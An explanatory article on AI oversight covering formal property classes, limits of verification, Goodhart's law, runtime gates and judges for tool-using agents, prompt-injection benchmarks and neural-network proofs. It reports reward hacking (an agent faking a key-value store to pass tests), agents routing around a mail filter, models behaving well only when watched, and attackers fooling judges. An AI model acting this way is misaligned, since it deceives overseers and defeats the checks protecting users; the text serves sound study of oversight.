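# Checkable properties and properties that matter in AI oversight

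## What it means to check a property, and why important ones resist it

AI oversight means finding out whether an AI system behaves acceptably, and stopping or correcting it when it does not. Developers, organisations that use the systems, outside testers and regulators all do this work. Most of it is checking, which means trying to establish whether a statement about the system is true. Some statements are much easier to check than others, and the ones people care about most tend to be the hardest.

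Suppose an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, reads a company's files and sends email for its staff. A few lines of code can enforce the rule "The agent never emails an address off the approved list" by comparing each recipient with the list and blocking the message if there is no match. But the company wants the agent never to leak private information, and checking addresses can't ensure that. The agent could send a colleague's medical history to an approved address whose owner shouldn't see it. It could paste a salary table into a public web page, or mention several harmless facts from which a reader can work out a harmful one. Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on what the information means, who receives it and what that person already knows.

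Compliance with the email rule is a checkable property because a fixed procedure can confirm or refute it with acceptable effort and without judging meaning. The property that matters is the absence of leaks. A company that relies on the list to prevent leaks is using it as a proxy. This depends on a linking assumption, here that private information gets out only through email to strangers. The company could instead have a second language model read every message and judge whether it leaks private information. That model would assess the property that matters, but it would make mistakes, and nobody can predict where.

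For a fixed amount of computing and human attention, the more a property concerns meaning or consequences, the weaker the guarantee one can get. This is a rule of thumb, though theorems support parts of it. Seshia and colleagues described a similar tradeoff in 2022, between the depth of the properties engineers verify and the complexity of the environments they consider. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) takes up this tradeoff.

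### Proof, monitoring and measurement

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), an article on AI-written code, sorts guarantees by coverage. Tests cover finitely many inputs, runtime checks cover each execution as it happens, and proofs cover all possible inputs.

A proof about the email agent would start from the mail program's code and show that no input can make it send a message to an unlisted address. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and blocks actions that break a rule, doesn't prove anything about future messages, but it will block any that break the rule when the agent tries to send them. Measurement means running the agent on a sample of tasks and counting failures. A thousand runs without a failure support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the agent fails on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of tasks. At 100,000 tasks a day, that could still mean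 up to about 300 failures, and the figure holds only if the tester drew the sample at random from the tasks the agent will face.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses sorting to illustrate the difference between measurement and proof. People accept a sorting algorithm because they can prove that it will order every admissible list, not because it has ordered many lists correctly. Checks for leaks of private information still mostly rely on testing many cases, with a fallible judge deciding which ones contain a leak.

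### Rules about one run and rules about several

Computer scientists classify rules by the kind of record that would show whether a system followed them. The basic record is a trace, the sequence of states or actions that a system goes through in one run. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treated a property as the set of infinite traces that satisfy it, and formally defined two classes of properties that Leslie Lamport had first described in 1977.

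A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, any trace that violates the property has a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. "Never emails an address off the list" is a safety property because once such an email is sent, the trace is a violation whatever follows. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, so every finite trace has some continuation that complies. With "Eventually answers every request", for example, an answer may still arrive after a week of silence, so no finite trace can show that the rule has been broken. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, a correct program must never stop with a wrong result (safety), and it must eventually stop (liveness).

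Safety in this formal sense is narrower than in everyday use and has little to do with danger. The bad thing can be anything that happens at an identifiable moment, so "never prints the letter q" is also a safety property. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions were the right ones, because good things and bad things "are not well-defined concepts".

Leaks do not fit this scheme well, because a single run often doesn't reveal them. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009), one system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. Another system always outputs the secret, which violates the policy. Yet every run of the leaky system is also a possible run of the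 compliant one, so no rule applied to one run at a time can allow the compliant system and forbid the leaky one.

Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about the whole set of a system's traces a hyperproperty. The standard example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what the public can observe. Another is a limit on the average response time over all runs. Checking noninterference requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the secret been different. By contrast, "no writing to the network after reading a file" concerns one trace, and a monitor can detect violations. But this rule is a crude substitute for confidentiality, because it also stops an agent that has opened a calendar from uploading a harmless holiday photo.

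### What no general checker can do

Even if the rule is exact and the checker can read the program's entire code, no general method can decide from that code whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice (1953) proved this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its wording. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) illustrates the difference by contrasting whether a program always terminates, which is a property of its behaviour, with whether it contains a while loop, which anyone can check by reading the text.

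The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. A perfect checker for "this program emails a stranger" can't exist, because it could be used to solve Turing's problem. For any program A, one could write a new program that runs A with its output suppressed and then emails a stranger. The new program sends the email exactly if A halts, so checking it would reveal whether A halts. Rice added that special methods would exist for particular functions, and practical verification consists of such methods.

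It is less clear how much of this applies to language models themselves. Agarwal points out that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. The known obstacle for them is that exact verification of neural networks is intractable in the worst case. Rice's theorem does apply to the programs that AI agents write, since agents write them in general-purpose languages.

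*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) works out that case in detail. An AI assistant submits small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper keeps one rulebook of permitted programs and another of forbidden ones, and must back every entry with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time, though the search for one may go on forever. Each program must follow three rules: it must never perform a forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe; it must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds; and it must eventually answer every request.

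Violations of the rule about the safe are easy to certify. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is the certificate, because anyone can run the program that far and see it happen. Compliance is harder to certify. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote, is that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. The program will therefore pass any test of feasible length, but a certificate of its safety would amount to a proof of the conjecture.

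Someone may prove Goldbach's conjecture one day, but the general argument does not depend on it remaining unproved. The search for a counterexample can be replaced with any computation, so that the program opens the safe if and only if that computation halts. A rulebook that covered every safe program and no unsafe one would then certify exactly the computations that never halt, which Turing's result rules out. Many individual programs can still be certified as safe. For example, a program whose code contains no instruction for opening the safe needs no further proof.

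With confidentiality, the gatekeeper can be unable to confirm either compliance or a violation. Two reports that agree so far may diverge later, so agreement never confirms compliance. If the reports differ at the same position, that confirms a leak. But if one report continues past the point where the other has paused, the gatekeeper cannot tell whether the paused run has stopped for good, which would reveal the secret, or is merely slow. The duty to answer requests is similarly hard to check. A thousand answers are no evidence about the next request, and an unanswered request may still be answered later.

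| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, restricted to the first T steps | Yes, at a cost of about T | Yes, at a cost of about T |

Pérez-Acle also proves that evidence can confirm a rule about visible behaviour exactly when a finite record of events can settle the matter for good. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule-writers to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. The advice is sound, and it also shows how proxies arise, since a signed attestation is easy to confirm but is nobody's ultimate aim.

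The last row of the table covers rules that apply only to the first T steps (and, for the duty to answer, to a fixed number of requests). The gatekeeper can check such a rule by running the program in isolation for that long and observing what it does, but in the worst case no checker that is always right can be much faster. Pérez-Acle shows this by constructing a program that runs the gatekeeper's own checker on itself and then defies the verdict. It opens the safe if the checker clears it and does nothing if the checker refuses it, so any verdict that arrives comfortably before step T is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore take about T steps on this one, however cleverly it analyzes the code. Panigrahy and Sharan had obtained a similar bound for the question of whether a program halts within T steps.

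To estimate how often a gatekeeper would run into these problems, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those could be detected within a few steps. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. However long it ran, the confidentiality test still refused up to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, which published the same endless report at different speeds in their two runs.

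Programs built to defeat a particular checker produced the opposite result. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on such programs, and only the one that ran the program for its full time limit judged correctly. The seven faster ones were wrong at every limit tried. The difficulty therefore comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. As Pérez-Acle says, the percentages do not carry over to deployed agents, because random instructions are a poor model of the code an agent writes. But for agents too, a checker's record on ordinary programs is a bad guide to its record on programs that someone, or some training process, has selected for passing it.

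Engineers work within these limits by rejecting whatever they cannot verify. For example, the Linux kernel's verifier accepts only extension programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. A separate theory addresses which rules a gate can enforce on an agent's actions. Some researchers respond to the whole difficulty by arguing that people can design AI systems to be verifiable from the start.

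### The specification gap

All of these results assume that the forbidden operation has already been specified. In Pérez-Acle's model it is a single instruction in the programming language, "a specified event, not a model of harm". A machine with unlimited computing power that could tell at once whether any program ever executes that instruction would overcome every obstacle described so far. It still could not determine whether the program does harm, because nobody has defined harm in terms a machine could look for.

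A specification is a precise written statement of what a system must or must not do, and the specification gap is the difference between that statement and what its writers wanted. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Engineers asked an AI agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's program delivered a sixfold gain in throughput and passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing. It exploited the benchmark's predictable values by regenerating them on demand. Krentsel and colleagues had not written into the requirements that a store must store what its users give it, and they remark that few people would think to do so.

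They attribute such failures to three gaps. The requirement gap, their name for the specification gap, lies between the written requirements and what people want. The model gap lies between the conditions the check assumes and those in the world; here, the check used predictable test values in place of arbitrary real ones. The evaluation gap opens when a check passes a program that violates its written requirements, usually because the tests missed a case. A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *claimcheck* that formal verification establishes that a program satisfies its specification, but not whether the specification captures what its author meant.

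Even a tiny request can be ambiguous. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4, with a single copy of each number. Another expects 1, 3, 4, because the 2 occurred twice and should be removed entirely. Either reading makes a good specification, so a program can provably meet the wrong one, and only the user can say which is right.

Writing better specifications helps, but Krentsel and colleagues doubt that anyone can ever certify that a specification is complete. People find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state the rule behind their judgement, and they discover some of their wishes only when something goes wrong. For example, a manager may realise that refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure one. Training a judge on people's past verdicts is not enough either, because two judges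 can agree with all of those verdicts and still disagree about the next case.

### Untested situations and hidden motives

Overseers who have a good specification, or can at least recognize a violation when they see one, still have to find the violations. Agarwal gives a minimal example in which a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 behave identically except on numbers between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries none of those numbers cannot tell them apart. However the tester spreads n trials, some untested interval at least 1/(n + 1) wide remains, and the cutoff between aligned and misaligned systems could fall inside it.

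The example is a little unfair to testers. Anyone who knew that the line was at 0.05 would test there, and anyone who could read the threshold off the system would not need to test. But in a large model, nobody knows which situations are critical or can yet read off the equivalent of the threshold. Some situations also cannot be staged. A laboratory cannot give a model real control of a power grid to see what it does, and a model may notice that a mock-up is not real.

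Claims about motives are also hard to check because different motives can produce the same behavior. Two models might handle private data flawlessly in every test, one because training gave it a stable disposition to protect privacy, the other because training taught it that testers punish leaks. Their traces in the tests are the same, so no safety property, liveness property or hyperproperty of those traces can distinguish them. The difference matters because a claim about a model's motive summarizes what the model will do in situations nobody has tested. The specification gap is also widest for motives, since there is no agreed account of what an intention to deceive would consist of inside a neural network. Overseers again rely on observable proxies, such as a model's written reasoning or the patterns of activity inside it.

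### Goodhart's law and the linking assumption

Proxies are unavoidable, and many of them work. The standard warning comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 and observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

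David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur in the email example if the company scores its agents by how many of their messages a judge flags as leaks. The best-scoring agent among many was partly lucky in the tasks it drew (regressional). An agent with no flags may be one that hardly sends any email (extremal). Deleting the words that trigger the judge lowers the count without stopping any leaks (causal). An attacker who wants the data can instruct the agent to phrase it so that the judge misses it (adversarial). Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to mean harm. The research surveyed in the 2026 paper also indicates that the gap between proxy and goal widens as optimisation pressure grows, whatever the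 optimiser intends. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing the intended task, as the key-value store did.

How much harm comes from optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models a proxy that differs from the goal by some error, and examines selecting an ever smaller top fraction of cases by the proxy. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, selection keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases falls towards zero, and further optimisation is useless. The correlation can also turn negative, and then pushing the proxy higher makes the true outcome worse. A measure's good record under light optimisation does not show which of these will happen under heavy optimisation.

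A linking assumption is a premise that must hold for the checked property to be evidence of the property that matters. Passing a check supports only the claim that the system meets its written requirements under the conditions the check assumed. To conclude that the system does what people want in the world, one must also assume that the requirements capture what people want and that the conditions resemble reality. Optimising a system against the check can make such an assumption false where it was previously true. For example, a list of approved email addresses may have been a fair protection against leaks when human staff had no other channel to the outside. If an agent also has a web browser and is trained on the number of tasks it completes, training will reinforce the runs in which it used a web form to send what the mail filter had blocked.

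## Rules that block an AI agent's actions

An AI agent acts by writing tool calls, short structured requests such as "send this text to this address" or "transfer this amount to this account". Ordinary software carries out each request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. A runtime monitor, which researchers often call a gate or a guardrail, usually sits in that software. Before each request is carried out, the monitor checks it against a set of rules and a record of what the agent has done so far. It then lets the request through, blocks it, replaces it or asks a person to decide. After a block, the agent normally gets an error message and can try something else.

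A gate that blocks an agent's actions according to fixed rules works the same way whether the model is competent, confused or following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The people who write the rules don't need to understand the model. The protection a gate gives depends on which rules it can enforce and how closely those rules match what people want to prevent.

### From execution monitors to rule languages

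The theory of such monitors predates AI agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations each occur at a definite point in a single run.

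One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. It allows every step until then, and afterwards it halts the program at the first attempt to send. In another example, a shop has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything else before it delivers the goods, but it can't make the shop deliver, because the shop can do nothing at all. Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property because a violation can be detected as soon as the time is up, but halting the program doesn't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing.

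In practice, enforcement also requires that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor receives every relevant step. For the ban on sending, someone has to find every way the program could send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents through a small language for writing rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The agent can pay the son without interruption, but it must ask before paying a new colleague who is also named Bob. In tests, such rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe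 code executions and all hazardous actions in a set of robot tasks, and added only milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robots, about 96 per cent of the alarms were correct, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazards.

Wang and colleagues' language lets rule writers use two very different kinds of condition in exactly the same way. Checking whether a payee is on a list of relatives takes only a lookup, but deciding whether a message contains sensitive information takes a judgement about meaning.

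*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as "authenticate before accessing data." Agent-C translates these rules into logical formulas. Before the agent can make a tool call, a solver (a program that tests whether logical formulas can be true together) checks whether the call would break a rule, given the agent's earlier actions. If it would, Agent-C has the model write a different call. In one test case, a customer asked to return a digital camera. An agent whose guardrail was another language model looked up the order and disclosed its details without establishing who was asking. Agent-C's rule requires a successful identity check first and requires that the order belong to the customer identified.

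Even careful rules can have small gaps. A shop's policy in the same tests allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule published by Kamath and colleagues accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card", so another check must confirm that the card exists and belongs to the customer. Writing the rules can be quick, at least for short policies. *Soteria* (2026) is a newer system of this kind. Its developers formalised the policies of three agent benchmarks in a few hours each, and spent most of that time reading the policy and checking the generated rules.

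### What a gate can enforce exactly

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out the limits using an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three policies:

- It never emails private personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

To enforce the daily cap, the gate needs a running total for each recipient and a clock that the agent can't alter. Suppose the cap is $500 and the agent has already sent Alice $300 today. The gate allows another $150, which brings the total to $450, and then blocks a request for $100 more. Revocation is simpler to enforce, because the gate only has to record whether it has happened. With either policy, the gate stops every violation and never blocks a permitted action. The cap is still a proxy, because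 it limits how much each recipient can get but not how much the user can lose in total.

Ray's theorem covers such cases in general. In Ray's sense, a gate enforces a policy if, whatever the agent requests, no forbidden sequence of actions ever takes effect and the gate never blocks or alters an action in a permitted sequence. A deterministic gate can enforce a policy in this sense if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can determine from its own memory whether the sequence so far is still acceptable. The gate may also use answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains private information, but the theorem assumes that those answers are always right.

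If the policy is a safety property, a gate can enforce it by tracking the sequence and refusing exactly those requests that would make it unacceptable. For the other half of the proof, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some endless forbidden sequence looks acceptable at every step, because every finite beginning of it could still continue in a permitted way. A gate that never interferes with permitted sequences has to allow each step, so it allows the whole forbidden sequence.

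Ray's gates can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because they have to decide at once whether to allow each payment. A gate that allows a payment can't take the money back if no confirmation comes, and a gate that blocks it may stop a payment that would have been confirmed. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. Ray also shows that in a sufficiently expressive rule language, no program can always tell whether a rule would ever block anything. Caps and revocations can be written in a restricted language for which such a program exists.

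### When the rule needs a judge

The theorem applies to the ban on emailing private information only if some procedure can always determine whether a text contains it. In practice, a fallible judge scores each message, and the gate blocks messages that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose.

Suppose a judge scores messages as high, medium or low risk. Of the leaks, it rates 70 per cent high, 25 per cent medium and 5 per cent low. Of the harmless messages, it rates 5 per cent high, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. The operator then has these options:

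| What the gate blocks | Leaks missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High scores only | 30% | 5% |
| High and medium scores | 5% | 20% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, implies that no rule based on these scores alone can beat the options in the table and random mixtures of them. Ray calls the resulting curve a frontier between missed violations and wrongly blocked actions. Adding software around the judge doesn't move the frontier unless the software uses information that the scores lack. Misses also add up over a long task. If a judge misses 5 per cent of violations and its errors are independent, an agent that attempts 20 violations has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one through.

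The source of an instruction is useful information. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical wording and actions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other, unauthorised one came from text returned by a tool, which an attacker might have written. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 96.7 per cent of pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in 56.1 per cent, barely better than guessing.

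An operator may want a guarantee that the judge misses no more than, for example, 5 per cent of violations. Conformal calibration can provide one without assuming how the scores are distributed. The operator collects examples of violations, has the judge score them and sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. The guarantee holds on average, provided that violations in use are like the examples. It doesn't limit how many acceptable actions are blocked, so even a gate that blocks every action satisfies it.

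Ray tested 23 judges, including commercial models and models built as guards, on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were legitimate user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Given one of each, the weakest judge scored the attacker's goal higher 66.0 per cent of the time and the strongest did so 85.8 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When Ray calibrated the judges to miss at most 5 per cent of violations, all 23 blocked everything. At a limit of 10 per cent, a gate using the small model Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate tasks.

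The result at 5 per cent is weaker evidence about the judges than it seems. Ray calibrated on half of the examples at a time, so each calibration used only 17 or 18 attackers' goals. Under the standard formula, n examples without a miss can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), which here is at best 1/19, or 5.3 per cent, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything to meet the 5 per cent limit. Certifying 5 per cent takes at least 19 examples, or at least 399 for a whole task of 20 steps with the allowance split equally among them. The judges were also given only bare instructions, without the context that a deployed gate could use. The 78 per cent is therefore better evidence of a real drawback, though it concerns one small model.

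Attackers can invalidate a certificate because their violations don't have to resemble the examples. When Ray added a short misleading text to what the judges read, the share of violations missed at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Ray also ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions:

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
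|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks, but only because it blocked most actions of any kind. The larger judge interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge's gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes this as proof that blocking changes what an agent does next, so a judge's scores on recorded behaviour can't show how well a gate will work in use.

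### General rules on recorded attacks

A gate would not need a judge if general rules about visible actions could catch most attacks. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five such rules. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing settings and operating devices. The researchers tested the rules without running an agent, by feeding actions from recorded runs of existing benchmarks to a monitoring program to see where it would have raised an alarm.

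One of the benchmarks, STAC, consists of 483 attacks whose steps each look harmless but do harm together. The rules flagged 347 of them, or 71.8 per cent. In AgentDojo runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 36 of the 123 runs without an attack (29.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 22.0 to 37.8). In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of runs without an attack.

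The fault lay in the recordings rather than the monitoring program, since four programs, one of them with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC attacks. The recordings lacked the events that the rules refer to. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later. A rule that requires approval for payments therefore flags every payment. The recordings also have no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could not use them to test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". They conclude that their rules ended up only detecting risky types of action, which a list of keywords could have done equally well. Such detection is nearly useless in banking, where the agent's job is to make payments.

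How bad a false-alarm rate of 29.3 per cent is depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that one run in 1,000 contains a successful attack, and that the rules perform as they did on the AgentDojo runs. In 100,000 runs, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No successful attack | 29,271 | 70,629 | 99,900 |

Only 70 of the 29,341 alarms, or about 0.24 per cent, would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent. Kekatos and colleagues describe their general rules as a filter for choosing which runs people should review, not as a way to block actions. Even then, reviewers would have to read 29 per cent of all runs to find 70 per cent of the attacks.

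A more specific rule, which flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in the account's earlier records, did better. In the banking tasks, it flagged 6 of 25 benign runs, compared with 11 for the general rule on payments, and detection of successful attacks fell only from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. There were few benign runs, but pooling runs from many models confirmed that false alarms fell.

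This rule depends on the agent's history, which is weak evidence if outsiders can write to it. Kekatos and colleagues reversed 94 per cent of the rule's alarms by tampering with the history. They then changed the rule to rely only on answers to lookups that the agent itself had made, and none of the tampering they had tried still worked. The two versions give identical results on untampered recordings, so a test without an adversary can't show which one is sound.

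The lack of approvals is a fault of these benchmarks, since other agent records contain them. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the policy requires agents to get the user's consent before changing anything. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs. Approval rules would be meaningful for these runs, but the runs have no attack labels, so nobody can measure how well the rules detect attacks.

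### Blocked actions and completed tasks

Fixed rules work much better when they have access to the facts they depend on. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies an airline's service agent in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and the booking software carried out any well-formed request, so the agent could cancel a booking against the policy without triggering an error. Of the failures in the tests, 78 per cent were silent in this way. The paper adds four gates that compare requests with the booking database, for example to check whether a ticket's fare, timing and insurance allow a cancellation.

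With gates that block forbidden actions, GPT-4o mini's task success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. Blocking raised success because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. An agent that makes a forbidden cancellation can no longer pass the task, but one whose cancellation is blocked still can. In one task, the user lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16.

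Nearly all of the gain came from the gate on cancellations, which blocked 161 requests, all correctly. A gate on baggage changes was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks because the rule it consistently applied represented the policy poorly. The researchers also wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, which may inflate the results. With the stronger GPT-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent in a test run only once. The gates brought no improvement in a retail version, where the shop's software already refused many forbidden requests.

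Kamath and colleagues also found that agents can complete more tasks when rules are enforced. On τ-bench tasks, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with the formal rules from 83.7 to 100 per cent and its task completion rate from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent and completion from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent.

Still, a gate guarantees only that a particular action does not happen. In one of the airline tasks, the agent ran into the same refusal repeatedly and failed all five attempts. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often a gate blocked unsafe actions on τ-bench and how often the agent completed tasks safely. The gate was a language model that compared each request with the written policy. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B as both agent and judge, the gate intercepted up to 94.1 per cent of non-compliant requests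 in the retail tasks, but the agent completed only 0.6 per cent of those tasks without a violation and another 20.9 per cent with a violation. In most settings, safe completion stayed below 5 per cent. The checking also at least doubled the text the models processed.

The most common violation in the retail tasks was inventing a customer or order identifier instead of looking it up. A judge that reads only the text of a request has trouble telling an invented identifier from a real one, so Sah and colleagues propose a fixed check that rejects any identifier that no earlier lookup returned. Kekatos and colleagues repaired their payment rule in much the same way.

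In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) survey 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. They treat the low rate of safe completion as the most significant finding on enforcement, and attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. The figures of Sah and colleagues don't support that explanation very well. The same agent completed 0.0 per cent of the retail tasks safely without any gate, so blocking can't have created the problem, though it didn't solve it. A low rate isn't inevitable under a gate either. With Agent-C, the open model Qwen3-32B completed 53.3 per cent of τ-bench's retail tasks in compliance with the rules, although the two studies used different models and different definitions of compliance. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as "Very Low" because it comes from one study on one benchmark.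 They give the same rating to seven of the nine main claims they assessed.

The survey's broader conclusion is better supported. It found no system that guarantees the safety of an agent's whole plan, because the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single actions or short sequences. Extending those guarantees to whole tasks would require a formal description of acceptable tasks, which language models have been unreliable at producing. On one benchmark the survey cites, GPT-4o translated planning problems from plain language into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1 per cent of the time but had the intended meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time.

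## Proofs about a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

A gate on an agent's actions works without examining the model's internals. For some small neural networks, researchers can instead prove how the network will respond to every input in a given range, including untested ones. The standard example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

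The designers first computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

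Anyone with enough time can check every entry in a table, but a network also produces outputs for all the input values between those entries. Even the 1.5 million simulated encounters developers had used to test the system can't cover all of those values.

### Rules about a single advisory

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved rules of the form "if the intruder is in this region, the network does not give that advice". Each rule sets limits on the network's five inputs and a condition that its output scores must meet.

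The proofs are difficult because each network has 300 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. If one knew which ReLUs were on (passing a number through) and which were off, the rest would be linear arithmetic, and a standard algorithm could determine whether any input breaks the rule. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the rule without fixing a combination first. It temporarily allows inconsistent values at the ReLUs, repairs them one by one, and considers the on and off cases separately only when the same ReLU keeps needing repair. If the search runs out of possibilities, no input breaks the rule.

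Six of the ten rules show the range of results:

| Situation | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar to the previous situation | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
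| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
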